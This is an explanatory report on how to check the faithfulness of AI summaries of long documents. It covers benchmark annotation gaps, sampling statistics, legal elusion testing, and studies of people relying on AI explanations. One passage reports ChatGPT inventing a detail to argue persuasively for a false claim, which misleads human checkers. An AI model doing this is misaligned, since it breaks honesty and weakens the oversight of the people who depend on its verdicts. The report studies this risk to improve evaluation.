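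Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether the annotators of their benchmark, *DocScope*, had missed evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, but 13 annotators wrote the answers and marked the pages, regions and facts that support them. The 1,124 final questions concern 273 documents, which average 51 pages. Four reviewers later examined 150 cases from the outputs of three models and judged whether the page a model had used contained evidence that the annotators should have marked.

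In four cases (2.67%), the page held essential evidence that was missing from the annotations. In another 16 (10.67%), the page could also support the answer, but the annotated evidence was already sufficient. The other 130 pages were only loosely related to the question, or the model had misread them. Feng and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is rare and unlikely to affect their results much.

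That conclusion is reasonable for these 150 cases but doesn't extend to the whole benchmark. The reviewers examined only pages that models had pointed to, so they couldn't find evidence that both the annotators and the models had missed. All four omissions were among the 50 cases drawn from GPT-5.4's outputs, a rate of 8%, and there were none among the cases from the other two models. A stronger search might find more. Counting both kinds, 20 of the 150 pages contained valid evidence that the annotations lacked. Because the benchmark requires exact page matches, each would count as an error by the model.

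The annotators' schedule makes some omissions likely. They spent 260 hours on the first round of annotation, or at most 57 minutes per document. The average document has about 24,600 tokens of text, or roughly 19,000 words, which takes 80 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, not counting time spent looking at charts or drawing boxes around tables. The annotators must therefore have mostly searched for the evidence rather than read everything.

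### The same fact in several places

Professional documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions from two existing benchmarks for "copies", which are places outside the official evidence that establish a required fact on their own. One question asks for the highest share of voters who thought a campaign had more mudslinging than earlier ones. The official evidence for the answer, 92%, is a chart on page 7, but the text on that page also gives the number, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34.

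In the main sample of 154 questions, 19.5% had at least one copy. The share varies greatly by document type. When Yuan and colleagues added an earlier sample from the same benchmark, they found copies for 14 of 26 questions (54%) about financial reports, but for only 4% of questions about tutorial slides.

The language model Claude made all the original annotations behind these figures, following a written protocol. Two people then independently annotated 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed 28 of the 30 questions for which Claude had reported a copy, and the other two had only looser restatements of the fact. Both reviewers also found copies for four of the 30 questions for which Claude had found none. Claude's errors were therefore mainly missed copies, and correcting for its errors would raise the 19.5% to between 30% and 33%. The correction depends on only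 15 questions from each benchmark, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

Unmarked copies of the evidence can considerably distort comparisons between systems. Yuan and colleagues tested four search tools and counted how often the first page returned held the required evidence. On the 46 questions whose evidence also appeared on another page, accepting copies raised the tools' scores by 13 to 24 percentage points. Over all 208 questions in the test, the gain was only 3 to 5 points.

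In the second benchmark, models cite passages from a list of candidates. Giving credit for copies of the official passage reversed the order of 11% of the pairs among the 65 better systems. GPT-4.1 remained first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a small model fine-tuned by the benchmark's makers rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favoured systems that cite many passages, since they were more likely to include the official one.

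Annotators also made mistakes. The official evidence pages were wrong for 12 of 220 questions from the first benchmark, for instance because an annotator had confused a page's printed number with its position in the file.

### Which questions survive

Models influence much of what ends up in these benchmarks, even where people make the final decision on every answer. Models draft the questions, and which drafts are kept then depends on whether models answer them correctly. There is a good reason for each filter, but together they make the remaining questions unlike those a reader would naturally ask.

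The first limit is that the drafting model sees only part of each document. For *DocScope*, the program selected the largest continuous stretch of information-dense pages in each document and showed the drafting model only those. This makes questions that link the opening pages to an appendix unlikely. Feng and colleagues compared their questions with human-written ones and found that the two sets largely overlap in a numerical representation of their meaning. This is good evidence that the topics are similar, but it doesn't show that the questions require the same kind of reading, or that the models' questions cover everything a person would have asked about those pages. Reviewers can correct or reject drafts, but they don't add questions the models missed.

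Filtering out questions that models can answer without the document has a clearer purpose. Feng and colleagues tried their drafts on six models to do this. Such a filter removes facts that the models remember from training, but it also removes facts that are easy to guess. The remaining facts are surprising, whereas most statements in an ordinary report are roughly what an informed reader would expect.

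Testing whether a passage is necessary favours facts that appear only once. *DocAttriBench*, another 2026 benchmark, labels evidence by hiding one part of a page at a time and keeping the part whose removal makes the correct answer least likely. If the fact also appears elsewhere on the page, hiding one copy makes little difference, and the question may be dropped as ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues compared the benchmark with its source collection and found that it kept 68% of the questions whose fact had no copy, but only 37% of those whose fact had one. They had no record of the filtering, so this is a correlation, but it fits the way the filter works. The leave-one-out test for *XL-DocBench* probably has a similar effect when two of the sampled sections contain the same fact. If the copy is in a section outside the sample, the test can't detect it.

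Filters for difficulty have the largest effect on scores. Chen and colleagues normally discard a question if all five drafting models answer it correctly. Suppose that five models each answer 95% of sound questions correctly and err independently. The filter would remove the 77% of questions that all five answer correctly, and each model would score only 78% on the rest. A reader who took the resulting 22% error rate as the models' error rate on ordinary questions would overestimate it more than fourfold.

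The same filter raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. When the official answer is wrong, models that read the document correctly appear to fail, so the question looks difficult and stays in. If 5 of 100 drafts have a wrong official answer, the filter just described keeps all 5 but only about 21 of the 95 sound questions, and the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 19%. With weaker models that are right 80% of the time, it would rise only to 7%. The filter therefore does more harm with better models, unless people recheck the answers afterward. Chen and colleagues do recheck them, which may be one reason their audit found so few errors.

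Because of all this selection, a score on such a benchmark can show that one model reads better than another, but not what share of the claims in a particular model's reports are unfaithful. Measuring that share requires a random sample of claims from the reports themselves.

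## Checking a sample of claims or pages

A checker can estimate the share of unfaithful claims in a model's reports by judging a random sample of the claims. Each sampled claim must still be compared with the whole source document, so this saves judging time but not much reading. Sampling the document's pages at random does reduce the reading, but a few random pages are rarely enough to judge whether a particular claim is faithful. They are more useful for estimating how much a summary has left out.

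### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

Krishna and colleagues tested claim sampling on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and some by models. They first compared judging whole summaries with judging single clauses. Three people rated the faithfulness of each summary as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the articles. Other freelancers, again three per summary, marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and each person's score for the summary was the share of clauses they marked as supported. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each summary's three scores on a 100-point scale.

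| Summaries | Spread, rating the whole summary | Spread, judging each clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (SQuALITY) | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Articles (PubMed) | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Articles, with models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging many judgments. One strict or lenient decision about a whole summary can shift its score by 20 points, while one unusual decision among two dozen clauses shifts it by four, and independent errors partly cancel out. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because different people did the two tasks. But both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and judging clauses gave more precise results for the same number of summaries.

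Krishna and colleagues tested partial annotation by reusing the clause verdicts they already had. They scored each summary using a random part of each checker's verdicts and compared these scores with the full ones. With half of the verdicts, the ranking of the summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means 89% to 95% of the pairs of summaries kept their order.

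The spread between checkers rose by 30% to 40%, about as expected, since halving a sample multiplies its standard error by √2, or 1.41. For the stories, the spread would be about 9 points instead of 6.8, still half that of the whole-summary ratings. For the articles, whole-summary ratings were more consistent than clause-by-clause ratings once each checker judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

The correlation is somewhat inflated because the half sample is part of the full set. Each of the three checkers had a different random half, so together they would have covered about 87.5% of the clauses (1 − 0.5³). In early tests, this worked better than giving all three the same half. A single checker who judges half of the clauses will probably rank the summaries less reliably.

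Checking only half of the claims also saves less than half of the work, because the annotator still has to read the whole novel. At the pace of Kim and colleagues' readers, someone who judges a single summary spends about six hours reading the novel and two hours judging the claims, so checking half of them would save about one hour out of eight.

### Rare errors

If a share *p* of all claims is unfaithful and a checker judges *n* randomly chosen claims, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 10% and 100 claims, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 4% and 16%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many claims. The total number of claims hardly matters, so a sample of 400 is almost as informative about 4 million claims as about 4,000.

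The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a model that confuses two characters may get several claims in the same summary wrong. If the correlation between errors in the same summary is 0.1, then 480 claims from 20 summaries give about as much precision as 145 independent claims. Spreading the sample over more summaries helps, but each additional summary may require checkers to read another long document.

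An error rate averaged over many texts is also weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose a summary has 24 claims, about the average in Kim and colleagues' study, and one is false. A checker who judges a random 12 has a 50% chance of missing it. With two false claims, the chance of missing both is 24% (12/24 × 11/23), and with three it is 11%. Under the strict rule, a sample can therefore show that a text fails but not that it passes. Even if all 12 checked claims are faithful, the other 12 could include up to three false ones at 95% confidence.

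If *n* random checks from a large collection find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, the error rate at which a sample would contain no errors only 5% of the time. For 100 checks, the limit is about 3%. If the checker misses 40% of errors, the limit rises to about 5%, because 100 such checks are only as informative as 60 perfect ones.

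| True error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error | Checks to estimate the rate to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 140 |
| 5% | 59 | about 290 |
| 2% | 149 | about 750 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,520 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,350 |

Kim and colleagues' readers needed 5.4 minutes per claim. At that rate, the 149 checks for an error rate of 2% would take more than 13 hours, not counting the time to read the documents, and would turn up three errors on average.

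Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial annotation may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. They did not consider this a practical concern because the systems of the time, BART, LongT5 and similar models from 2022 or earlier, made plenty of errors. But a sample of fixed size reveals less about the remaining errors as models improve.

### Reading random pages

Reading random pages is an even worse way to find a particular error. Suppose one page of a 297-page report contradicts a claim. A checker who reads 30 random pages, which takes about an hour and a quarter, will find that page 10% of the time (30/297). To have a 95% chance of finding it, the checker would have to read 283 pages. Even if three pages contradict the claim, a checker who reads 30 random pages will miss all three 73% of the time.

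A small sample of claims can be enough to estimate an average. A checker who samples pages at random to find a particular one needs to read far more, because the chance of finding it equals the share of the document read. A keyword search will usually do better, but the pages it finds are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate what is on the others.

Random pages are better used to check for omissions. Fox and colleagues listed every fact in a transcript and looked each one up in the note, and a checker can do the same with only part of a document. The lookup is quick because the checker only has to search the summary. If 30 random pages contain 40 important facts and the summary includes 28 of them, it covers roughly 70% of the document's important facts, give or take 14 percentage points. The real margin of error is probably wider, because facts on the same page tend to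 be related. Facts that appear on several pages are also more likely to be sampled, so without a correction, those facts will count too heavily in the estimate.

### Checking more where errors are likely

A checker who suspects that some kinds of claims are wrong more often can check more of those. In this approach, called risk-based sampling, the checker usually divides the claims into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each.

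Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, 200 of which give figures or dates. A checker judges 100 random claims from this group and 100 from the other 800, and finds 15 false claims in the first sample and 2 in the second. The raw rate of 17 in 200, or 8.5%, is too high because figures and dates make up half the sample but only a fifth of all claims. Each checked claim represents two claims in the first group and eight in the second, so the estimated number of false claims is 15 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 46, or 4.6% of the total.

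If every claim has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, weighting each verdict by the inverse of that chance keeps the estimate unbiased. A wrong guess about where the errors are makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A spot check that covers only suspicious claims does not measure errors in the rest.

In this example, risk-based sampling found 17 errors in 200 claims, while a simple random sample of the same size would have found about nine. It estimated the overall error rate only slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.5. Risk-based sampling is therefore most useful when someone intends to correct the errors. Its estimates can also jump, since finding one more false claim among those judged safe would raise the estimated total from 46 to 54.

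Checkers can also sample more heavily where an error would be more serious. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause the same weight but noted that some matter more, for example in medical summaries. A hospital might check every dose in a set of summaries and only a sample of the other claims.

### Pooled judgments

People who test search engines have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they can't judge whether every document in a collection is relevant to a query. Random sampling doesn't help when relevant documents are very rare. If 100 out of 500,000 documents are relevant, a random sample of 500 will contain an average of 0.1 relevant documents. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), which describes a test of search systems on COVID-19 research, makes the same point about most collections of this kind.

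The standard solution is pooling. TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations, put it into practice. Several systems search the same collection, and people judge the highest-ranked documents from each, perhaps the top 100. Documents outside this pool count as not relevant. According to *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023), the method depends on a deep enough pool and on systems that rank relevant documents near the top and differ enough from one another.

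The resulting labels can be unfair to later systems, because a relevant document that nobody judged counts against a new system that finds it. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) uses random samples of the ranked documents instead of judging only the top ones. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) considers having a model judge the documents that people didn't judge.

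It is hard to know how much a pool has missed. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) cites an early study that found TREC's pools fair to systems that had not contributed to them. But the available tests of a pool use only systems that existed when researchers built it, so they can expose a problem but can't rule one out. Feng and colleagues' check for missing evidence has the same limitation, because their reviewers looked only at pages that models had pointed to.

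For faithfulness, researchers could run several search tools over the source document and have people read the pool of all passages the tools return for a claim. This works well for finding support. But if nothing in the pool supports the claim, it should not automatically count as unsupported, because the decisive passage may lie outside the pool, as it sometimes did in Metropolitansky and Larson's news collection.

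### The discard sample

Lawyers can estimate what a search has missed. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side has validly requested, and there may be millions to search. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or $2.45 each, and about 24,000 were handed over. Lawyers therefore often have software rank the documents, read those at the top, and discard the rest unread. They then review a random sample of the discards to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

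*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a 2026 article on the site of ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example of the calculation for an imagined collection of 5 million documents. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who generally want stricter checks.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
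|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Software discarded unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The discard sample alone gives an elusion rate of 2% (40 out of 2,000), which implies 80,000 missed documents. The lawyers believe they have found 250,000, so they estimate their recall at 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. For a sample of this size, the 95% range is about 70% to 81%.

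Recall calculated from all three samples is only 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%, with a range of about 35% to 40%. The two ranges are too far apart for sampling error to explain the difference. The discard sample doesn't include the relevant documents that people read and wrongly rejected.

The example assumes that 40% of the documents reviewers rejected were relevant, which is extreme, but ACEDS also cites results from real reviews. In five comparisons from a 2024 study, the estimate based on discards alone was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the one based on all the groups. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the discard sample implied a recall of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

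The three-part sample comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, a case about chicken prices in which Gilbert (2018) ordered the parties to sample 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the three groups and combine them. An expert then judges the documents without knowing which group each came from, because a reviewer who knew they were seeing only discards would expect them to be irrelevant. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but not decisive, and the parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important.

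Lawyers still use this design. In a *Joint Progress Report* (2026), the parties to an antitrust case over health insurance payments asked a Massachusetts court to approve samples of 400, 400 and 1,200 documents and a minimum recall of 70%.

### When a low elusion rate is misleading

A low elusion rate can still mean many missed documents if the discard pile is large. Favro, a special master appointed by the court to settle disputes over evidence, dealt with such a case in the 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius had searched its emails and handed over 54 documents. It then reviewed a random sample of 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro gave 2% as an example of a rate below which parties might agree to stop searching.

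However, the company had discarded 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant, roughly ten for every document handed over in that round. The sample contained only two relevant documents, so the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. Another keyword search then found 28 more documents, all relevant.

Favro noted that the sample included none of the 28 documents and saw this as a reason to doubt it. This is weak statistical evidence, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time even if the company had done everything correctly. But Favro was right to order another search, since all 28 documents found by keyword were relevant, compared with only two of the 2,397 read at random.

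Samples in this field can be less precise than their size suggests. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on a sample size of 2,399, which is enough to estimate an elusion rate to within 2 percentage points. In a pile the size of Deal Genius's, 2 percentage points is about 13,250 documents. When the rate is close to zero, the margin is much smaller, but it can still be large compared with the number of relevant documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success."

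### What courts require

Recent US rulings generally accept the discard sample but differ on what else lawyers must check. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes a case in which both sides agreed to sample the documents marked as not relevant. The plaintiffs also wanted samples of the documents marked as relevant and of those never collected for review. In August 2026, the court refused both requests. It reasoned that rechecking documents already due to be handed over can't reveal missing ones, and that the parties had already agreed to test the uncollected documents before the review began. In Forrest's example, not checking the documents marked as relevant would raise the estimated recall only from 37% to 40%.

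A court in New Jersey took a stricter view in 2025, in a case about insulin prices. As eDiscovery Today (2025) reports, one defendant wanted its sample to leave out documents that had gone through quality control. The judge feared this would make the recall estimate unreliable and, following the chicken case, ordered sampling from the full set of documents.

Courts also differ on what the other side may see. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) covers a case in which LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to identify relevant documents. The court applied the same rules as for older software and did not make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific gap in the documents LinkedIn handed over. A month later, eDiscovery Today (2026) reported that another judge saw merit in a regulator's request for a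 random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked as not relevant. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes an order that let Uber audit samples of the opposing lawyers' decisions about their clients' social media posts.

LinkedIn had also used 25 search strings to narrow the collection before applying the AI tool, and the court allowed this. A sample of the documents the tool discarded can't include any that those searches had already removed. ACEDS points out that if search terms find half of the relevant documents and the later review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. The same problem arises when a search tool selects passages from a long document and a checker is given only those passages.

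### Discarded claims

A faithfulness study can estimate how many errors a checker missed by sampling the claims it passed as faithful. Suppose a checker judges 10,000 claims and flags 600, half of them correctly. A more careful second checker then reviews 400 random claims from the 9,400 that passed and finds eight errors, or 2%. That implies that the first checker missed 188 errors and caught 300 of 488, a recall of 61%, with a range of about 45% to 79%. At 5.4 minutes per claim, the second review takes 36 hours, not counting the time to read the source documents.

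To avoid the problem in Forrest's example, the second checker should also judge some of the flagged claims, without knowing which ones the first checker flagged. Lawyers can usually judge a document by reading that document alone, but the second checker may have to search a whole book to confirm that a claim has no support. If the search misses any support, the first checker's recall will look worse than it is.

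## Assisted reading

A checker who can't read all of a long document can use software to choose where to look. Locating the evidence was the slowest step for the annotators in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, so good software could save a lot of time. It can search for words, highlight passages that probably bear on a claim (hints), suggest possible errors, or present arguments for a verdict. The checker still has to do some reading in every case.

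| Help | To accept a claim, the checker still reads | To reject a claim, the checker still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | The text around the matches | Matches for every synonym, then possibly the whole document |
| Hints | The highlighted passage and enough context to understand it | The rest of the document, unless a hint contradicts the claim |
| Proposed errors | As much as without help, because the model may have missed an error | The passage that contradicts the claim, or the whole document if there is none |
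| Argument for a verdict | The passages the argument cites | The cited passages if they contradict the claim, otherwise the whole document |

### Hints in a short story

Krishna and colleagues tested whether hints help people check summaries of science fiction stories. To find the best program for producing hints, they first took 125 clauses from human-written summaries, marked the story sentence that best supports each one, and counted how often eight programs ranked that sentence near the top. The best program, SuperPAL, ranked it in the top three 61% of the time and in the top ten 77% of the time. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, ranked it in the top three 38% of the time.

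For the main experiment, the researchers altered 50 claims by changing a name or adding a negation, and adjusted the rest of the summary so that it didn't give the change away. Annotators judged these claims and 50 unaltered ones with no hints, with up to five SuperPAL highlights, or with perfect hints marked by hand by the researchers.

| Hints | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) | Median time per claim | Same, first five claims |
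|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Perfect | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Hints didn't make the annotators more accurate, and they only sped up the first few claims of each summary. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to annotators learning the story after a few claims, so that they can find the right passage themselves. Even perfect hints saved less than about five minutes over five claims, on a story that takes about 20 minutes to read. The saving could be larger for a 297-page report, because a checker would take much longer to learn its contents, but the experiment didn't test this.

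Of five annotators who had used automatic hints on other, mostly model-written summaries, four found the hints useful only sometimes, and three said that hints alone were not enough for a verdict. One had started by skimming but found it easier to read the entire document first.

### Why hints fail for unsupported claims

A hint finder ranks passages by how well they match a claim, even if none of them supports it. If the finder locates support for the claim, the checker can stop reading. If the highlighted passages are irrelevant, either the document contains no support or the finder has missed it, and the checker has to search the document to find out which.

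A checker who skips that search will wrongly reject supported claims, just like one who reads only part of a document. If 90 of 100 claims have support and the finder includes the supporting sentence among its five highlights 68% of the time, as SuperPAL did, the checker will reject about 29 supported claims along with the 10 unsupported ones. About three quarters of those 39 rejections would be wrong. With a finder that succeeds 95% of the time, nearly a third of the rejections would still be wrong.

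The experiment was also more favorable to hints than ordinary use would be. Each altered claim was originally true, so the story contained a sentence that contradicted the altered version, and a hint could point to it. When a model invents an event, the story may not contain such a sentence.

These results date from 2023 and SuperPAL from 2021, but language models can now search a whole novel at once. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) gave models the full text of a classic novel and an excerpt of literary criticism with a quotation removed, and asked them to find the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 65% of 292 excerpts, while a search tool that compares numerical representations of meaning succeeded on 4.5%.

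One of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read the novels, tried 40 of the excerpts using keyword search and plot summaries. The researcher found 22 of the quotations and Gemini found 25, a difference too small to show which is better. But Gemini took an average of 45 seconds per excerpt, while the researcher took 12 minutes. Some answers counted as wrong were reasonable, since several passages can support the same interpretation.

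A modern finder could therefore make supported claims much quicker to check. But every excerpt in this test had a missing quotation to find, so the test didn't measure how often a model would correctly report that a book contains no evidence.

### Critiques from a model

A model can also point to possible errors instead of possible support. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to critique short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. Paid labellers then listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of passages of roughly 1,600 to 3,000 words. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They worked either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model, any of which they could adopt with a click. Each critique was shown with the model's estimate of how helpful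 it was.

With the critiques, the labellers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They left most of the critiques they used unedited, so they might have accepted whatever the model offered. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. The writer of each summary then judged whether the labellers had found the flaw and whether their other objections were valid.

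Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them (the standard error was 5 percentage points for each figure). The share of objections that were valid was almost the same, at 71% with critiques and 73% without. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The critiques therefore helped labellers find more real flaws, but anyone who uses the resulting labels also has more false objections to weed out.

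Even with help, the labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The gain for faithfulness alone is probably smaller than 50%, since most of the model's critiques were about omissions and objections about accuracy increased only modestly. The critiques also led people to find something wrong with 78% of the model-written summaries instead of 54%, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody independently checked the extra objections to these summaries.

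### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Explanations that argue for a verdict are faster to use but riskier. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group of 16 saw only the claims, another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claims with a short ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict. The other two groups tested ways to reduce the risk from such explanations.

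People were right 59% of the time with only the claims, 73% with the paragraphs, and 74% with the explanations. Each claim took them 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs and 1.0 minute with an explanation, so on these figures explanations look like the better help.

However, ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims. On those claims, people who saw its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the paragraphs. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so most apparently didn't notice a problem. When people overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

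A more accurate assistant raises checkers' average accuracy but does not solve this problem. If people rely on explanations as much as they did in this study, explanations give higher average accuracy than paragraphs once the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, people would score 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. But with explanations they would still catch only 35% of the assistant's errors, and they would score below the 95% they would get by accepting every verdict. Average accuracy is a poor guide if the labels are meant to test a model, because the checker needs to notice when the model is wrong.

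### Labels that checkers see first

Checkers may also lean towards a model's label when the model gives no argument for it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this with 410 annotators who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. Five annotators labelled each quotation. The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. Seeing the suggestions didn't save the annotators time.

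Showing annotators a model's suggestions can seriously affect gold labels. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were identical. Agreement also rises when several annotators see the same suggestion, so a high kappa is weak evidence that such labels are good. Krishna and colleagues' hints, which contained no verdict, did not raise agreement.

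Assigning themes is subjective, and people may reasonably change their minds when they see a good suggestion. They have less reason to do so when labeling faithfulness. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its label first.

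Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because the two conditions covered different topics and GPT-4o may have corrected some human mistakes. Another person re-examined 537 cases where the judges and GPT-4o disagreed. Among the cases that judges labelled from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. Some judges overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, even though the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. A model's label can therefore correct a judge's careless reading as well as mislead the judge, and the agreement rate can't show which happened more often.

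Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, planted errors to see which ones people miss. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. People caught 82% of the figures with a typing error or an invented digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions, although these appeared at the bottom of every screen. A checker who confirms that a suggested figure is in the document may not ask whether it is the right kind of figure.

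Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the others, presumably because accepting took less work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. This suggests that faithfulness checks should require equal work for either verdict. Kim and colleagues partly did this by requesting quotations for both accepted and rejected claims.

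A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, nor did it matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors people would have made without one.

### Remedies

One remedy is to show people the evidence but hide the verdict. Another is to show them arguments for both sides. Si and colleagues tested both, as did Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. Participants in the DeepMind study judged sentences from the company's Gemini models with the help of web searches. The researchers compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using about 70 people for each.

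They concentrated on the 280 sentences where their assistant was least confident. The assistant's verdict was correct for only 60.5% of these, while unaided people were correct about 70% of the time. The table shows how accurate people were in each study when the model's verdict was correct and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Si: model right | Si: model wrong | Jain: model right | Jain: model wrong |
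|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | 71% | 62% |
| Evidence without a verdict | 79% | 54% | 79% | 64% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% | not tested alone | not tested alone |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 87% | 43% | 86% | worse than no help |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | no clear change | no clear change |

Showing people evidence without a verdict has worked best. In both studies, it helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when the model was wrong. It was also the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences, from 69% to 73%. Search results alone had little effect, so the benefit apparently came from the short quotations the assistant had picked out. Hiding the verdict works better than adding evidence to an explanation. In Si and colleagues' study, people who saw both the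 explanation and the evidence took 2.7 minutes per claim, longer than with the paragraphs alone, and were still misled more often.

Showing people arguments for both sides protects them from wrong verdicts but loses most of the benefit of right ones. In Si and colleagues' study, accuracy with both arguments was about 69% when weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, slightly below the 73% for paragraphs alone. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim by inventing a detail, and readers who saw only the arguments had no source to check it against. Jain and colleagues included the evidence with each argument, and it still made no clear difference.

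The benefit of evidence also depends on how practised the reader is. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants later, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence alone no longer helped these participants, and evidence with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate. Similarly, Krishna and colleagues found that hints stopped saving time after the first few claims in a summary.

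Another remedy is to have checkers record a verdict before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels personal attributes of speakers, does this to keep judgments independent. In several cases, the model's output then revealed something an annotator had missed. This order also lets researchers count how often people change their verdicts after seeing the model's label and check whether the changes were right.

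This remedy has had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that, in one-off decisions, such interventions reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which also reviews the evidence, notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

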